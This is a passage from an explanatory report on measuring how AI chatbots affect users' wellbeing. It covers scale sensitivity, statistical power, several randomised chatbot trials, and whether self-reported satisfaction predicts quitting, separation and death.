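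Psychotherapy is harder to place in the table. The Happier Lives Institute estimates that it produces five times as much wellbeing per dollar as cash transfers, but that ratio depends on cost as well as effect, so each patient doesn't necessarily gain five times as much. Therapists also treat people who are already unwell, and aim to change the feelings that WHO-5 measures. If patients' WHO-5 scores have an SD of 18, a 10-point difference is an effect of 0.56 SD, and a trial of a depression treatment needs about 51 people per group to detect it. A general-purpose chatbot has mostly healthy users, who have less room to improve.

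### Global questions and closer ones

To detect the effect, a company can ask about the part of life the intervention should change. If an app is meant to reduce debt, the company can ask about satisfaction with money. The OECD provides ten such questions, answered on a 0 to 10 scale, about areas such as standard of living, health, personal relationships and work. The whole set takes about three minutes.

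An intervention should have a larger effect on a measure closer to what it targets. Suppose the debt-advice chatbot raises satisfaction with finances by 0.3 SD, and a fifth of that carries over to life satisfaction. The trial would need 174 people per group to detect the first effect and about 4,400 to detect the second. Narrower questions can also be less noisy. The women in Krueger and Schkade's study gave more consistent answers about their lives at home (0.74) and their work (0.68) than about their lives as a whole (0.59).

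The period a question covers also matters. In 2025 the OECD removed three questions about yesterday's feelings from its core set, partly because they need such large samples, and added one about pain over the past seven days.

However, which scale is most sensitive depends on what the intervention changes, and it isn't always the more specific one. Cash transfers improved subjective wellbeing almost twice as much as mental health. The Swedish lottery winners were more satisfied with their lives, but the rise in their happiness was too small to be statistically significant. Money seems to change how people judge their lives more than how they feel day to day. A companion chatbot might do the reverse, so a loneliness scale or WHO-5 would suit it better than the Cantril ladder.

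A narrow question can also miss harm elsewhere. If lonely users talk to a companion chatbot every evening, they may feel less lonely but see less of their friends, sleep worse and neglect their work. A loneliness score would capture only the improvement. Life satisfaction should reflect all these effects, but would change detectably only if their net effect were large. A sensible trial would therefore use a narrow question to test whether the product has its intended effect, and a few others to check for harm.

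The company has to name its main question before the trial begins. If it uses the ten OECD questions to test a product that has no effect, and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%, assuming the answers are independent. In practice the answers are correlated, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

### The 10-point rule for WHO-5

A statistically significant effect is probably not due to chance, but it may be too small for anyone to notice. The 10-point rule of thumb for the WHO-5 is meant to identify changes that people would notice. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, uses it as the threshold for a clinically relevant change. Researchers usually cite *The WHO-5 Well-Being Index* (2015), a review of 213 articles, as the source of the rule.

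The rule is older than the review and has a weak basis. It appears on the scoring sheet of the *WHO (Five) Well-Being Index* (1998), published by the Psychiatric Research Unit at the Danish hospital where the psychiatrist Per Bech worked on the scale. The sheet states in one sentence that a 10% difference indicates a significant change, and it cites "John Ware, 1995" but no data from the WHO-5 itself. WHO (2024) republished the index with a score below 50 as the suggested sign of poor wellbeing, but gave no threshold for change.

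Schougaard, de Thurah and colleagues (2018), in *Test-retest reliability and measurement error of the Danish WHO-5 Well-being Index*, give a way to check the rule against noise. They had 554 Danish outpatients with epilepsy fill in WHO-5 twice, typically 22 days apart. The scores were fairly reliable (0.81), but the typical error in one person's score was 8.5 points. A change between two scores contains the error in both, so the smallest change that is unlikely to be noise in one person is:

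1.96 × √2 × 8.51 ≈ 23.6 points

If the errors follow a bell curve, about 40% of people whose wellbeing hasn't changed will still see their scores move by 10 points or more, and about 20% will appear to have improved meaningfully. Schougaard and colleagues didn't ask patients whether their mental health had changed between the surveys, so some of the measured error may have been real change. Only a third of the patients completed both questionnaires, and they tended to be the healthier ones.

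The 10-point rule is therefore a poor way for an app to decide whether one user has improved, and it is too strict for judging a group's average. A 10-point rise in the average is about half an SD, almost four times the effect of cash transfers on subjective wellbeing. An average gain of 2 points could mean that one user in five gained 10 points and the others gained nothing, which most people would consider worthwhile. A company can compare the share of people in each group who improved by 10 points, since noise produces about as many false improvements in both.

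Life satisfaction has no equivalent rule for what counts as a meaningful change. *What is a clinically relevant improvement on an 11-point single-item rating scale?* (2025) proposes a threshold of 1.5 points, but for a question about how well the immune system is working. If we applied that threshold to life satisfaction, the average effect of unemployment wouldn't count as meaningful.

### What a null result means

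When a trial finds no significant effect, the product may do nothing, or its effect may be too small for the trial to detect. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, helps distinguish the two.

A trial of an AI assistant with 500 people per group might find that the assistant raised life satisfaction by 0.02 SD. The standard error would be √(2/500) = 0.063 SD, so the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.10 to 0.14 SD, or about −0.2 to 0.3 points. It would be misleading to say that this trial found "no effect on wellbeing", because the assistant may have helped people as much as a cash transfer does or harmed them almost half as much as unemployment does.

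If a trial with 40,000 people per group found the same effect of 0.02 SD, the interval would run from 0.006 to 0.034 SD, so the effect would be significant but clearly small. If it instead found an effect of exactly zero, the interval would run from −0.014 to 0.014 SD, and the company could reasonably say that the assistant has no effect of 0.02 SD or more in either direction. It still couldn't rule out an effect of 0.003 SD, the size at which the debt-advice chatbot pays for itself.

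The company should therefore decide in advance on the smallest effect worth caring about, and make the trial large enough to rule it out. This matters especially when the company wants to show that a product is safe, because a small trial will usually find no harm even if there is some.

Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. If the true effect is 0.05 SD, a trial with 500 people per group has only a 12% chance of detecting it. The observed gain must be at least 0.124 SD to be significant, so every trial that reports a significant benefit overstates it by a factor of about 2.5 or more. If companies publish only their successes, products that do very little will appear to work well.

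The Swedish null result on happiness is also hard to interpret. A simple comparison of 400 large winners with the other 2,900 players would have 80% power only for effects of about 0.15 SD or larger. Large winners did report being slightly happier, and winning may well have caused the difference. A significant effect on life satisfaction and a nonsignificant one on happiness don't establish that happiness rose less.

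### Small effects on a hundred million people

An effect too small for most trials to detect can still add up to a lot. If an assistant raises life satisfaction by 0.02 SD, or 0.04 points, for a hundred million users over a year, the total is:

0.04 points × 1 year × 100 million people = 4 million WELLBYs

At the Treasury's £13,000 per WELLBY, that is £52 billion, or £520 per user. This seems a lot for a benefit hardly anyone would notice, which may be a reason to doubt that the standard price applies to gains this small. But even at a tenth of the price, the total is £5.2 billion. An assistant that lowered life satisfaction by 0.02 SD would do harm of the same size, and a trial with a few hundred people would not detect it.

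The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In a population of 100 million, a rise of 0.04 points could mean that five million people gained a point and one million lost one.

A company with that many users could detect the effect, since two groups of 39,200 people make up less than 0.1% of them. Outside researchers would struggle to recruit as many, so they would depend on the company for access or data. At this scale, chance is no longer the main source of error. In the app whose users answer either 7 or 3 and average 6.2, the assistant's group would average 0.04 points higher if, for every 1,000 users, 12 more unhappy ones failed to reply in that group than in the other. This would happen even if nobody's life had changed, and recruiting more people doesn't remove the error.

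Rewarding a system for the score is harder still, because the system has to learn from the effects of single changes. If the whole assistant raises the score by 0.02 SD, one change to how it replies might raise it by 0.002 SD, and detecting that would take 3.9 million answers per group. A company that surveyed 10,000 users a week would need 15 years to collect enough answers for both groups.

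## What wellbeing scales have shown in trials of chatbots

Five recent randomised trials of chatbots that measured wellbeing had between 486 and about 2,300 participants, far too few to detect a gain of 0.05 points on one life satisfaction question. Researchers have addressed this by combining many questions into one less noisy score, or by recruiting distressed people, who have more room to improve. Trials with distressed people have found gains. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran two trials with the general public in Britain and found no lasting gains.

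### Twenty minutes of advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth, about 250 people, discussed a hobby or interest. The eight groups differed in how the chatbot was set up, such as whether it was told to give specific advice and whether it was given the person's details.

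Participants answered ten questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. These included WHO-5 and the ONS questions, and the others covered topics such as mood, sleep, aches, social life and feelings about work. Luettgau and colleagues combined the answers to all 90 questions into one wellbeing score using factor analysis, a method for finding what a set of answers has in common.

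At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Right after the conversation, the change in the problem groups' wellbeing score was roughly 0.09 standard deviations lower than the hobby group's (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), and both groups were back near where they had started.

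The trial was more precise than its size suggests because people's pooled scores correlated at 0.89 or higher from one survey to the next, compared with 0.59 for the life satisfaction question that Krueger and Schkade tested. The trial can therefore rule out more than a very small lasting advantage on the pooled score.

The trial provides much less evidence about life satisfaction. WHO-5 and the ONS4 supply only nine of the 90 questions, and the main analysis doesn't report their results separately. If talking about a problem had raised the answers to those nine questions by 0.2 SD and left the other 81 unchanged, the pooled score would have risen by only about 0.04, assuming all the questions counted equally. That is at the edge of the interval, so the trial could have missed a gain that a company would value highly.

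The hobby group was also an unusual control, because it got advice too. The chatbot made suggestions about hobbies, and most people followed them. Discussing a problem therefore raised the share who followed advice by only 16 percentage points. Across the whole trial, followers' scores improved by 0.11 more than other people's (0.06 to 0.15). Even if the advice caused all of that improvement, the extra followers would raise the average by only:

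0.16 × 0.11 ≈ 0.02

The trial could not have detected this. The advice may not have caused the improvement anyway, since people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better soon. People in the hobby group who followed advice improved at least as much (0.17, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.28).

The dip straight after the conversation makes sense, since people had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. A company that surveyed users at the end of each chat would conclude that the hobby conversations were better for people, but a survey two weeks later would have found no difference.

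### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied longer use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the trial, Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. They trained a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it wrote. Adding it made the replies warmer, with more humour and claims to have feelings, and subtracting it made them cold and formal. They randomly assigned each participant one of five strengths for the whole trial. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

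People who discussed emotional topics rated their mood immediately before and after every chat. The relationship-seeking versions left them 2.5 points happier on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding versions (1.4 to 3.7). This advantage shrank over time, from about 3.3 points in the first session to about 1.8 in the twentieth, assuming both trends were straight lines.

Before and after the four weeks, participants also completed WHO-5 and short scales for depression and anxiety, loneliness, and social contact, 23 questions in total. Kirk and colleagues reduced the answers to an emotional health score, which mainly combined WHO-5 with the depression and anxiety questions, and a social health score, which covered loneliness and social contact.

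| Comparison after four weeks | Emotional health, SD | Social health, SD |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking against relationship-avoiding | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Emotional topics against politics | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) | Not significant |

WHO-5 has much more weight in the emotional health score than among Luettgau and colleagues' 90 questions, so this result is better evidence about the scale, though the paper still gives no separate result for it. The interval is also narrow. If WHO-5 moved in line with the pooled score and had a standard deviation of 18 points, a month with the warmer chatbot changed it by less than one point in either direction.

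The result in the second row of the table may not mean that emotional conversations caused harm. Kirk and colleagues compared these participants with another 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. After a month, those who kept discussing emotional topics were no worse off than the one-time users (0.01 SD, −0.04 to 0.07), while those who kept discussing politics were about 0.09 SD better off. They suggest that emotional conversations did no direct damage but were a missed opportunity. That is a reasonable guess, but the two studies recruited people separately, so nobody was randomly assigned to one chat or to twenty.

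Wellbeing did not change, but attachment did. People with the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when each week's conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100) and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (by 5.8 points, interval 3.2 to 8.5). They also liked the chatbot less over time, and its lead in how engaging people found it shrank from 11 points to 4. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of all participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this pattern.

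A moderately warm setting was the most popular and scored highest for engagement and attachment. Kirk and colleagues found that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to it. A company that judged its chatbot by users' mood after each chat, or by whether they wanted to come back, would choose that setting without measurably improving users' lives.

### Gains among distressed people

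In a trial in Mexico, an app called Mindsurf raised WHO-5 scores for six months. The app combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary, self-assessments and guided exercises, all based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, used Facebook and Instagram adverts to recruit 1,964 women with at least mild psychological distress and low or middle incomes. Half got the app immediately, and the other half got it after six months.

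| Time since the start | WHO-5 without the app | Gain from the app | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 33.8 | 5.5 | 4.2 to 6.8 |
| Two months | 35.1 | 5.7 | 4.2 to 7.2 |
| Six months | 38.2 | 4.6 | 2.9 to 6.3 |

The gains are between 0.24 and 0.32 SD, about twice the effect of cash transfers on subjective wellbeing. They are below the 10-point threshold for WHO-5, but that threshold is too strict for a group's average. Over the six months, 24% of the women with the app had very poor wellbeing (a score of 25 or less), compared with 34% of those without it.

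Economists and mental health specialists had forecast that the Mexican trial would find a gain of 0.12 to 0.18 SD on an index that combines WHO-5 with scales for depression, anxiety and stress. The actual gain was about 0.3 SD in the first two months. Earlier trials of AI mental health products had also found about 0.3 SD, but they had a median of only 148 participants, and small trials tend to overestimate effects. The Mexican trial had 13 times as many participants and found a similar effect.

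Most of the women soon stopped using the app. In the first week 82% opened it, but by the last week only 10% did, and the average woman used it for about four hours in all. A company that judged the app by usage would have thought it was failing. At three months, Angelucci and colleagues randomly extended access for half of the app group. These women used the app 39% more than the others, but their WHO-5 scores were no better. The women may have kept up habits they learned early on. They reported more breathing exercises and regular sleep routines, and slept about ten minutes longer a night.

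A waiting list is a weak comparison, though. Women who had answered an advert for emotional support and then had to wait six months may have felt let down, and those with the app may have expected to feel better. Angelucci and colleagues told a random subset of participants what the researchers hoped to find, which did not increase the effect. The effect was also no larger among participants with a stronger tendency to give socially acceptable answers. These checks make it unlikely that participants were deliberately trying to please the researchers, but they don't rule out effects of disappointment or expectation.

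In a trial led by Anat Schoshani, researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks with Kai, a chatbot for emotional support, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waiting list. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, the students who used Kai improved more than both other groups in anxiety, life satisfaction and wellbeing. The differences were modest but still present three months later. Depression also fell more in the Kai group than in the waiting-list group, but not more than in the therapy group.

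This is the only controlled trial described here with a separate result for life satisfaction, and the chatbot did better than a real treatment. However, about 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up, and different kinds of students may have left each group. If Kai mostly lost students it hadn't helped, while the therapy group mostly lost students who had recovered and lost interest, the chatbot would look more effective than it was. The students also knew which treatment they were getting, and they rated themselves.

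### Gains among ordinary students

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a wellbeing app called Flourish on 486 American undergraduates who had not been selected for distress. Half were asked to use it at least twice a week for six weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. The app's chatbot talks with students about their feelings and suggests activities such as writing down three good things or complimenting somebody.

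After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than students on the waiting list (0.33 SD). They also became less lonely over the term than the waiting-list group and felt a stronger sense of belonging at their university. The app made no detectable difference to negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Cachia and colleagues did not use the Cantril ladder, the ONS4 or WHO-5. Their closest measure was the Flourishing Scale, which asks about meaning, relationships and engagement. Scores on it held steady in the app group and fell slightly in the waiting-list group.

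The evidence is fairly weak. Of the 11 main tests of whether the groups diverged over time, eight were significant at the 5% level, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for running 11 tests. That correction is harsh because the measures overlap, and eight results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Cachia and colleagues also accept that the benefits might come from taking part in something supportive rather than from this app in particular. Two of them work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares.

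### Mood after a chat and mood on an ordinary day

A better mood straight after a chat is the easiest result to produce. *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life* (2025), by Schöne, Salecha and colleagues, reports gains from structured conversations in research with 2,922 people. Cachia and colleagues point out that this research measured the gains only once, in a lab. It can't show whether anyone was happier the following week. Kirk and colleagues measured both mood after chats and emotional health after a month, and found that mood improved but emotional health did not.

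Mood can still be a useful measure. Angelucci and colleagues also tracked it with a weekly WhatsApp message asking each woman to pick a happy, neutral or sad emoji. Women with the app were 10 percentage points more likely to pick the happy one in the first week and about 20 points more likely in weeks four to six. The gap then narrowed but stayed above zero throughout the six months. WHO-5 scores improved over the same period.

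The timing of the question may explain the difference. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated their mood right after a chat, so the ratings mostly reflect the chat. The Mexican women answered on a schedule set by the researchers, whether or not they had opened the app that day. If a chatbot improves people's lives, it should also improve the moods they report at these scheduled times.

Women with the app were 9 percentage points less likely to reply to the weekly messages than women without it. If the women who didn't reply were unhappy, the weekly results overstated the app's benefit. The main surveys had no such gap, so the WHO-5 results are more trustworthy.

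### Before-and-after scores without a comparison group

Companies often report that users felt better after some weeks with a product. A study of the mental health app Ash used the life satisfaction question that the OECD recommends, but it had no comparison group. Even a study with a good question needs a comparison group, because people's answers change for reasons unrelated to the app.

Such changes can be large. Among the Mexican women without Mindsurf, the average WHO-5 score rose 4.4 points, from 33.8 after one month to 38.2 after six, which is almost as much as the app added at six months. A company that gave these women a useless app and compared the two surveys could have reported the rise as a benefit of the app. Some of the rise may have come from women dropping out between the surveys, but dropout would also affect a company's comparison of its own users.

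People tend to look for help when they are feeling unusually bad, and many would soon feel better anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose the average answer to a life satisfaction question is 7, and people join an app when their own answers average 4.5. If repeated answers correlate at 0.59, as in Krueger and Schkade's study, the expected average the next time is:

7 − 0.59 × (7 − 4.5) ≈ 5.5

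The users appear to gain a point from an app that did nothing. If a company claimed this gain lasted a year, it would be claiming £13,000 of benefit per user at the Treasury's value for a WELLBY. The size of the apparent gain would depend on how people came to join, since someone who signs up because a friend recommended the app is less likely to be at a low point.

A missing comparison group can also hide a benefit. Students using Flourish had about the same flourishing scores at the end of the six weeks as at the start, while scores on the waiting list fell. Without the waiting list, the app would have appeared to have no effect on flourishing. Loneliness fell in both groups as students settled in, so a before-and-after comparison would make the app appear responsible for improvement that would have happened without it.

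### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison | Wellbeing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 British adults | One chat, follow-up at 2–3 weeks | Chat about hobbies | No lasting difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | Four weeks | Colder version of the same chatbot | No difference |
| Angelucci and colleagues | 1,964 distressed Mexican women | Six months | Waiting list | WHO-5 up 0.24 to 0.32 SD |
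| Schoshani's trial, from Psychiatric News | 995 distressed students | 12 weeks, follow-up three months later | Waiting list and group therapy | Modest gains in life satisfaction and wellbeing |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 American students | Six weeks | Waiting list | Positive feelings up 0.33 SD, no change in depression |

Differences in distress explain part of the pattern. The Mexican women without the app averaged about 35 on WHO-5, well below the cutoff of 50 that suggests poor wellbeing, so they had plenty of room to improve. On the index that combines WHO-5 with the other scales, the app helped women with moderate distress the most (0.42 SD). But it also helped those with mild distress by 0.21 SD, several times the largest benefit within either British trial's interval. Flourish also seems to have helped students who weren't selected for distress. The British samples were probably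 less distressed on average, but that alone can't explain a result so close to zero.

The comparison group probably matters more. Everyone in the British trials talked to a chatbot, so those trials compared kinds of conversation, while the waiting-list trials compared having the app with not having it. Both kinds of result could be right. If chatting to any friendly chatbot raised wellbeing by 0.2 SD, a trial comparing two friendly chatbots would show no difference, while a trial against a waiting list would show a gain of 0.2 SD. Schoshani's result is evidence that weak comparisons don't explain everything, because Kai also beat group therapy.

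Time spent with the chatbot is a less convincing explanation. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to theirs for roughly 100 to 200 minutes in total, not far short of the 242 minutes that the Mexican women spent on Mindsurf. But Mindsurf taught techniques that people could use after closing the app, while the British participants had open conversations with general-purpose models. Luettgau and colleagues' study, with its single 20-minute chat, is the only one where the short duration may well explain the null result.

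The choice of scale mattered less in a distressed group than among ordinary students. In the distressed group, WHO-5 was about as sensitive as the clinical questionnaires. After a month with Mindsurf it had changed by 0.32 SD, compared with 0.31 for depression and 0.20 for anxiety. Life satisfaction, the broadest measure, improved in Schoshani's trial. Among ordinary students, Flourish affected positive feelings and loneliness but not symptoms that most of them didn't have, so a trial that measured only depression would have found no effect.

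The age of the models limits all of these findings. Luettgau and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, Flourish ran on the same family of models, and Kirk and colleagues chose a model much smaller than the leading ones of the time because they needed access to its internal workings. Newer chatbots give better advice and remember far more about their users, which could make them more helpful or make people more attached to them, and these trials can't show which.

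One larger trial could distinguish between most of the explanations. It would randomly assign both distressed and contented people to a therapy app, a general-purpose chatbot or neither. Researchers would survey everyone on days unrelated to their use of the product, and report WHO-5, life satisfaction and every other scale separately. If people given the general-purpose chatbot improved more than those given neither, and the therapy app did no better than the chatbot, the benefit would come from having somebody or something to talk to. If only the distressed people improved, a company would have little reason to expect its ordinary users' scores to rise.

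## Whether reported feelings predict later behaviour and outcomes

The chatbot trials mostly measured what people reported about themselves. Researchers can't observe a feeling directly to check a rating of 7, but they can test how well ratings predict later behaviour or outcomes, which is called predictive validity. If people who say they hate their jobs quit no more often than people who say they love them, job satisfaction scores probably mean very little.

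The OECD recommends wellbeing data as an early warning system on the grounds that people's answers are "heavily correlated" with their later health, education, work and voting. Most of these correlations are real, but feelings don't always explain them.

### Leaving a job, a partner or a home

Kaiser and Oswald (2022) ran the largest test in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*. They used about 700,000 observations on tens of thousands of people, taken from three annual national surveys that follow the same people over time. The data cover Germany from 1984 to 2018, Britain from 1996 to 2020 and Australia from 2001 to 2020.

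Kaiser and Oswald tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health predicted whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital by the following year. People usually rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10 in Germany and Australia and from 1 to 7 in Britain. Kaiser and Oswald call the four outcomes "get-me-out-of-here actions", because someone who leaves was presumably unhappy with what they left. They accept that hospital visits fit this idea less well, since a doctor or relative may make the decision.

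In all three countries, people with lower ratings were more likely to leave. According to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*, workers who rated their job 2 on the seven-point scale had a 25% chance of quitting, and those who rated it 6 had a 10% chance. The magazine gives the period as the next quarter, but the study looked a year ahead. If the relationship is linear, each extra point lowers the chance of quitting by nearly four percentage points.

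The relationship between reported feelings and later behaviour and outcomes was close to a straight line in most cases, though it tended to be steeper among dissatisfied people. British separations were the clearest exception. Models that allowed for a curve explained little more than a straight line did.

Gloomy people might rate everything low and also change jobs a lot. To account for this, Kaiser and Oswald compared each person with their own average over the years and adjusted for changes in things like income, marriage and children. The pattern stayed much the same, except that it became flatter for British hospital visits, where the probabilities on their chart run from about 5% to 25% before these adjustments and from about 8% to 14% after them.

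They also compared the satisfaction rating with economic and social facts, including household income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. The table gives R², the share of the variation in who left that each model explains. In each pair, the first figure is for the satisfaction rating and the second is for the economic and social facts.

| Action | Germany | Britain | Australia |
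|---|---|---|---|
| Moving house | 0.091 / 0.089 | 0.177 / 0.173 | 0.195 / 0.220 |
| Separating | 0.154 / 0.151 | 0.192 / 0.180 | 0.193 / 0.191 |
| Changing jobs | 0.103 / 0.090 | 0.044 / 0.020 | 0.200 / 0.186 |
| Hospital stay | 0.135 / 0.132 | 0.162 / 0.165 | 0.127 / 0.129 |

The single rating did better in nine of the 12 comparisons, but half of the gaps were 0.003 or smaller. The comparison also slightly favoured the single rating, because both models included a separate term for each person, which absorbs everything about them that stays the same. Education rarely changes in adulthood, so it had little left to explain. Still, one number did about as well as a long list of facts that took far more effort to collect.

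Predicting what one person will do is much harder. Three-quarters of the workers who rated their job 2 out of 7 didn't quit, so an app that predicted a resignation after every low rating would usually be wrong.

### Two people who both answer 7

The answers must carry information, because numbers picked at random wouldn't forecast anything. The near-straight line is also relevant to the dispute over whether the steps on the scale are equal. It makes very uneven steps less likely, but doesn't rule them out. The line would show that the steps are equal if every equal loss of satisfaction raised the chance of leaving by the same amount, but nobody knows whether people decide to leave that way. The steps at the bottom of the scale could be twice as big as those at the top, and the line would still be straight if people at the bottom were half as sensitive to each unit of lost satisfaction.

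Prediction is even weaker evidence about whether two people mean the same thing by a number. Suppose Ana and Ben rate their jobs the way they rated their lives, so Ana reports her true satisfaction and Ben reports 3 plus half of his. Each quits once their true satisfaction drops to 4, which Ana reports as 4 and Ben reports as 5.

| Year | True satisfaction of both | Ana's answer | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
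| 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Ana and Ben both quit after the third year. Each gave their lowest answer just before leaving, so the answers predicted quitting perfectly. But Ben's 7 in the first year meant a satisfaction of 8, while a 7 from Ana would have meant 7. An employer who offered help to everyone answering 4 or less would have reached Ana but not Ben.

The most careful part of Kaiser and Oswald's analysis compares people with their own averages. This removes any fixed shift in how a person uses the scale, so it can't detect whether such shifts exist. Their simpler comparison between different people is somewhat reassuring, because low ratings went with leaving there too. That relationship would have been much weaker if people used the scale in wildly different ways, but moderate differences like those found with the calibration questions would leave it mostly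 intact.

### From one part of life to the whole

Kaiser and Oswald used job satisfaction to predict quitting, housing satisfaction to predict moving and, in Germany, satisfaction with family life to predict separation. They didn't test whether the Cantril ladder or the general life satisfaction question predicts these actions, so their study is much more direct evidence for questions about parts of life than for the scores that most proposals for AI would use.

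A question about life as a whole would probably predict a particular action less well than a question about the relevant part of life, since a change in one part moves the overall answer only a little. A small drop in life satisfaction could come from a worse job, an illness or a bad marriage, so a company that sees only the lower score can guess that something has gone wrong, but not what the person is likely to do about it.

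There is some evidence that answers to whole-life questions predict later outcomes. Scientific American cites a 2001 study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years, and a 2012 study, co-written by Oswald, that linked life satisfaction in adolescence to higher income in adulthood. Both outcomes take years to appear and have many causes, so the studies are better evidence that the answers are meaningful than that a small change in them matters.

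### Happiness and how long people live

Many studies have found that happy people live longer. The best-known challenge comes from Liu, Floud and colleagues (2016) in *Does happiness itself directly affect mortality?* They used the Million Women Study, a long-running survey of British women, to record how often the women felt happy, then followed them through health service records for about ten years. The main analysis covered 719,671 women with a median age of 59, none of whom had heart disease, cancer, a stroke or chronic lung disease at the start. During the study 31,531 of them died.

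The table shows the death rate of women who were happy only sometimes, rarely or never, relative to that of women who were happy most of the time.

| Adjusted for | Relative death rate |
|---|---|
| Age only | 1.29 |
| Age and treatment for common conditions, such as diabetes or depression | 1.21 |
| Age and personal characteristics, such as smoking and deprivation | 1.14 |
| Age and self-rated health | 1.02 |
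| All of these | 0.98 (95% interval 0.94 to 1.01) |

Poor health seems to make people unhappy and also shortens their lives, so unhappiness predicts death without necessarily causing it. The results were the same for stress and a lack of control.

If unhappiness makes people ill, adjusting for illness hides part of its harm. Liu and colleagues accept that unhappiness could kill partly through smoking, for example. However, the adjustment covers only health at the start of the study, so if unhappiness did much damage over the following ten years, it should still have shown up in the death rates.

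A second weakness is that women rated their own health, and unhappy women may have rated it worse than it was, which would make the adjustment too strong. This is less of a risk among the 550,737 women who called their health good or excellent, and the unhappy women in that group still didn't die sooner. The findings are less certain for heart disease than for cancer because fewer women died of heart disease. They also don't cover men or younger women.

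A smaller study, *Happy people live longer because they are healthy people*, found the same pattern on a five-point scale. After adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity, each extra point of happiness was associated with a 15% lower risk of death. The link disappeared when all the health and social factors were included.

Recent work has cast doubt on a related finding about purpose in life, which is closest to the ONS4 question about whether the things people do are worthwhile. The OECD cites a 2019 study of purpose and death among its evidence for early warnings. Sias and Turtle (2026), in *The importance of baseline health in linking life purpose to longevity*, repeated its analysis on 5,953 Americans aged 50 or over and then measured health more carefully. The figures compare the risk of death for people with the least purpose to that for people with the most:

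| Years after the survey | No health measures | The usual health measures | Better measures, including lung function and grip strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 3.38 | 2.59 | 1.77 |
| 5 to 8 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.20 |
| 9 to 12 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The link weakens across each row with better measures of health, and down each column as people who were already seriously ill die and leave the sample. Sias and Turtle conclude that health explains much of the link. They can't tell whether poor health reduces people's sense of purpose or a lack of purpose damages health, since either would produce these results. The estimates are also imprecise. The interval around 1.20 runs from 0.66 to 2.20, so a sizeable effect of purpose remains possible.

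Life satisfaction also varies with income and existing illness. In *Life satisfaction as compared with traditional risk factors*, a study of heart disease in 153,810 people, 49% of the least satisfied group had an income below £18,000, compared with 16% of the most satisfied group. The least satisfied were also about three times as likely to have diabetes at the start. Showing that dissatisfaction itself harms the heart requires separating its effect from the effects of these differences. *Longitudinal associations between positive psychological factors and cardiovascular health*, a study of only about 100 people, found that more satisfied people had smaller later increases in inflammation, but found no link between satisfaction and later changes in cholesterol, blood sugar or clotting.

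There is little evidence from poorer countries, and Kaiser and Oswald write that nobody knows whether their pattern holds there. *Unhappiness and mortality* examined deaths in a large Thai cohort over the four years after a 2009 survey. Its model included initial health, but the health measures didn't significantly predict who died. In the Million Women Study, women in fair or poor health had a 67% higher death rate than women in better health, so the Thai measures may have been too weak to remove the effect of illness. Sias and Turtle also found that existing illness distorts results most in the first four years.

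Suicide may be an exception to the sceptical findings. The Thai paper cites Finnish research in which unhappy people had about seven times the risk of death from intentional injury over 20 years. It is easier to see how unhappiness could cause these deaths than how it could cause cancer. They are also rare, so a study of all deaths could miss an effect on them.

### Votes

The World Wellbeing Movement, which campaigns to make wellbeing central to policy, claims in *The 2026 UK Wellbeing Report* (2026) that higher wellbeing increases the government's share of the vote. Cotofan (2026), who wrote the full report, compared British regions at general elections from 1997 to 2024, measuring wellbeing as life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7.

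The campaign's headline is that one extra point of life satisfaction goes with about 30 percentage points more of the vote for the governing party. Regional averages almost never move that far. The standard deviation is about 0.15 points, and a rise of that size goes with:

0.15 × 30 = 4.5 percentage points

The equivalent for turnout is 3 points. Cotofan found that wellbeing usually predicted these outcomes as well as household income and unemployment did, and sometimes better.

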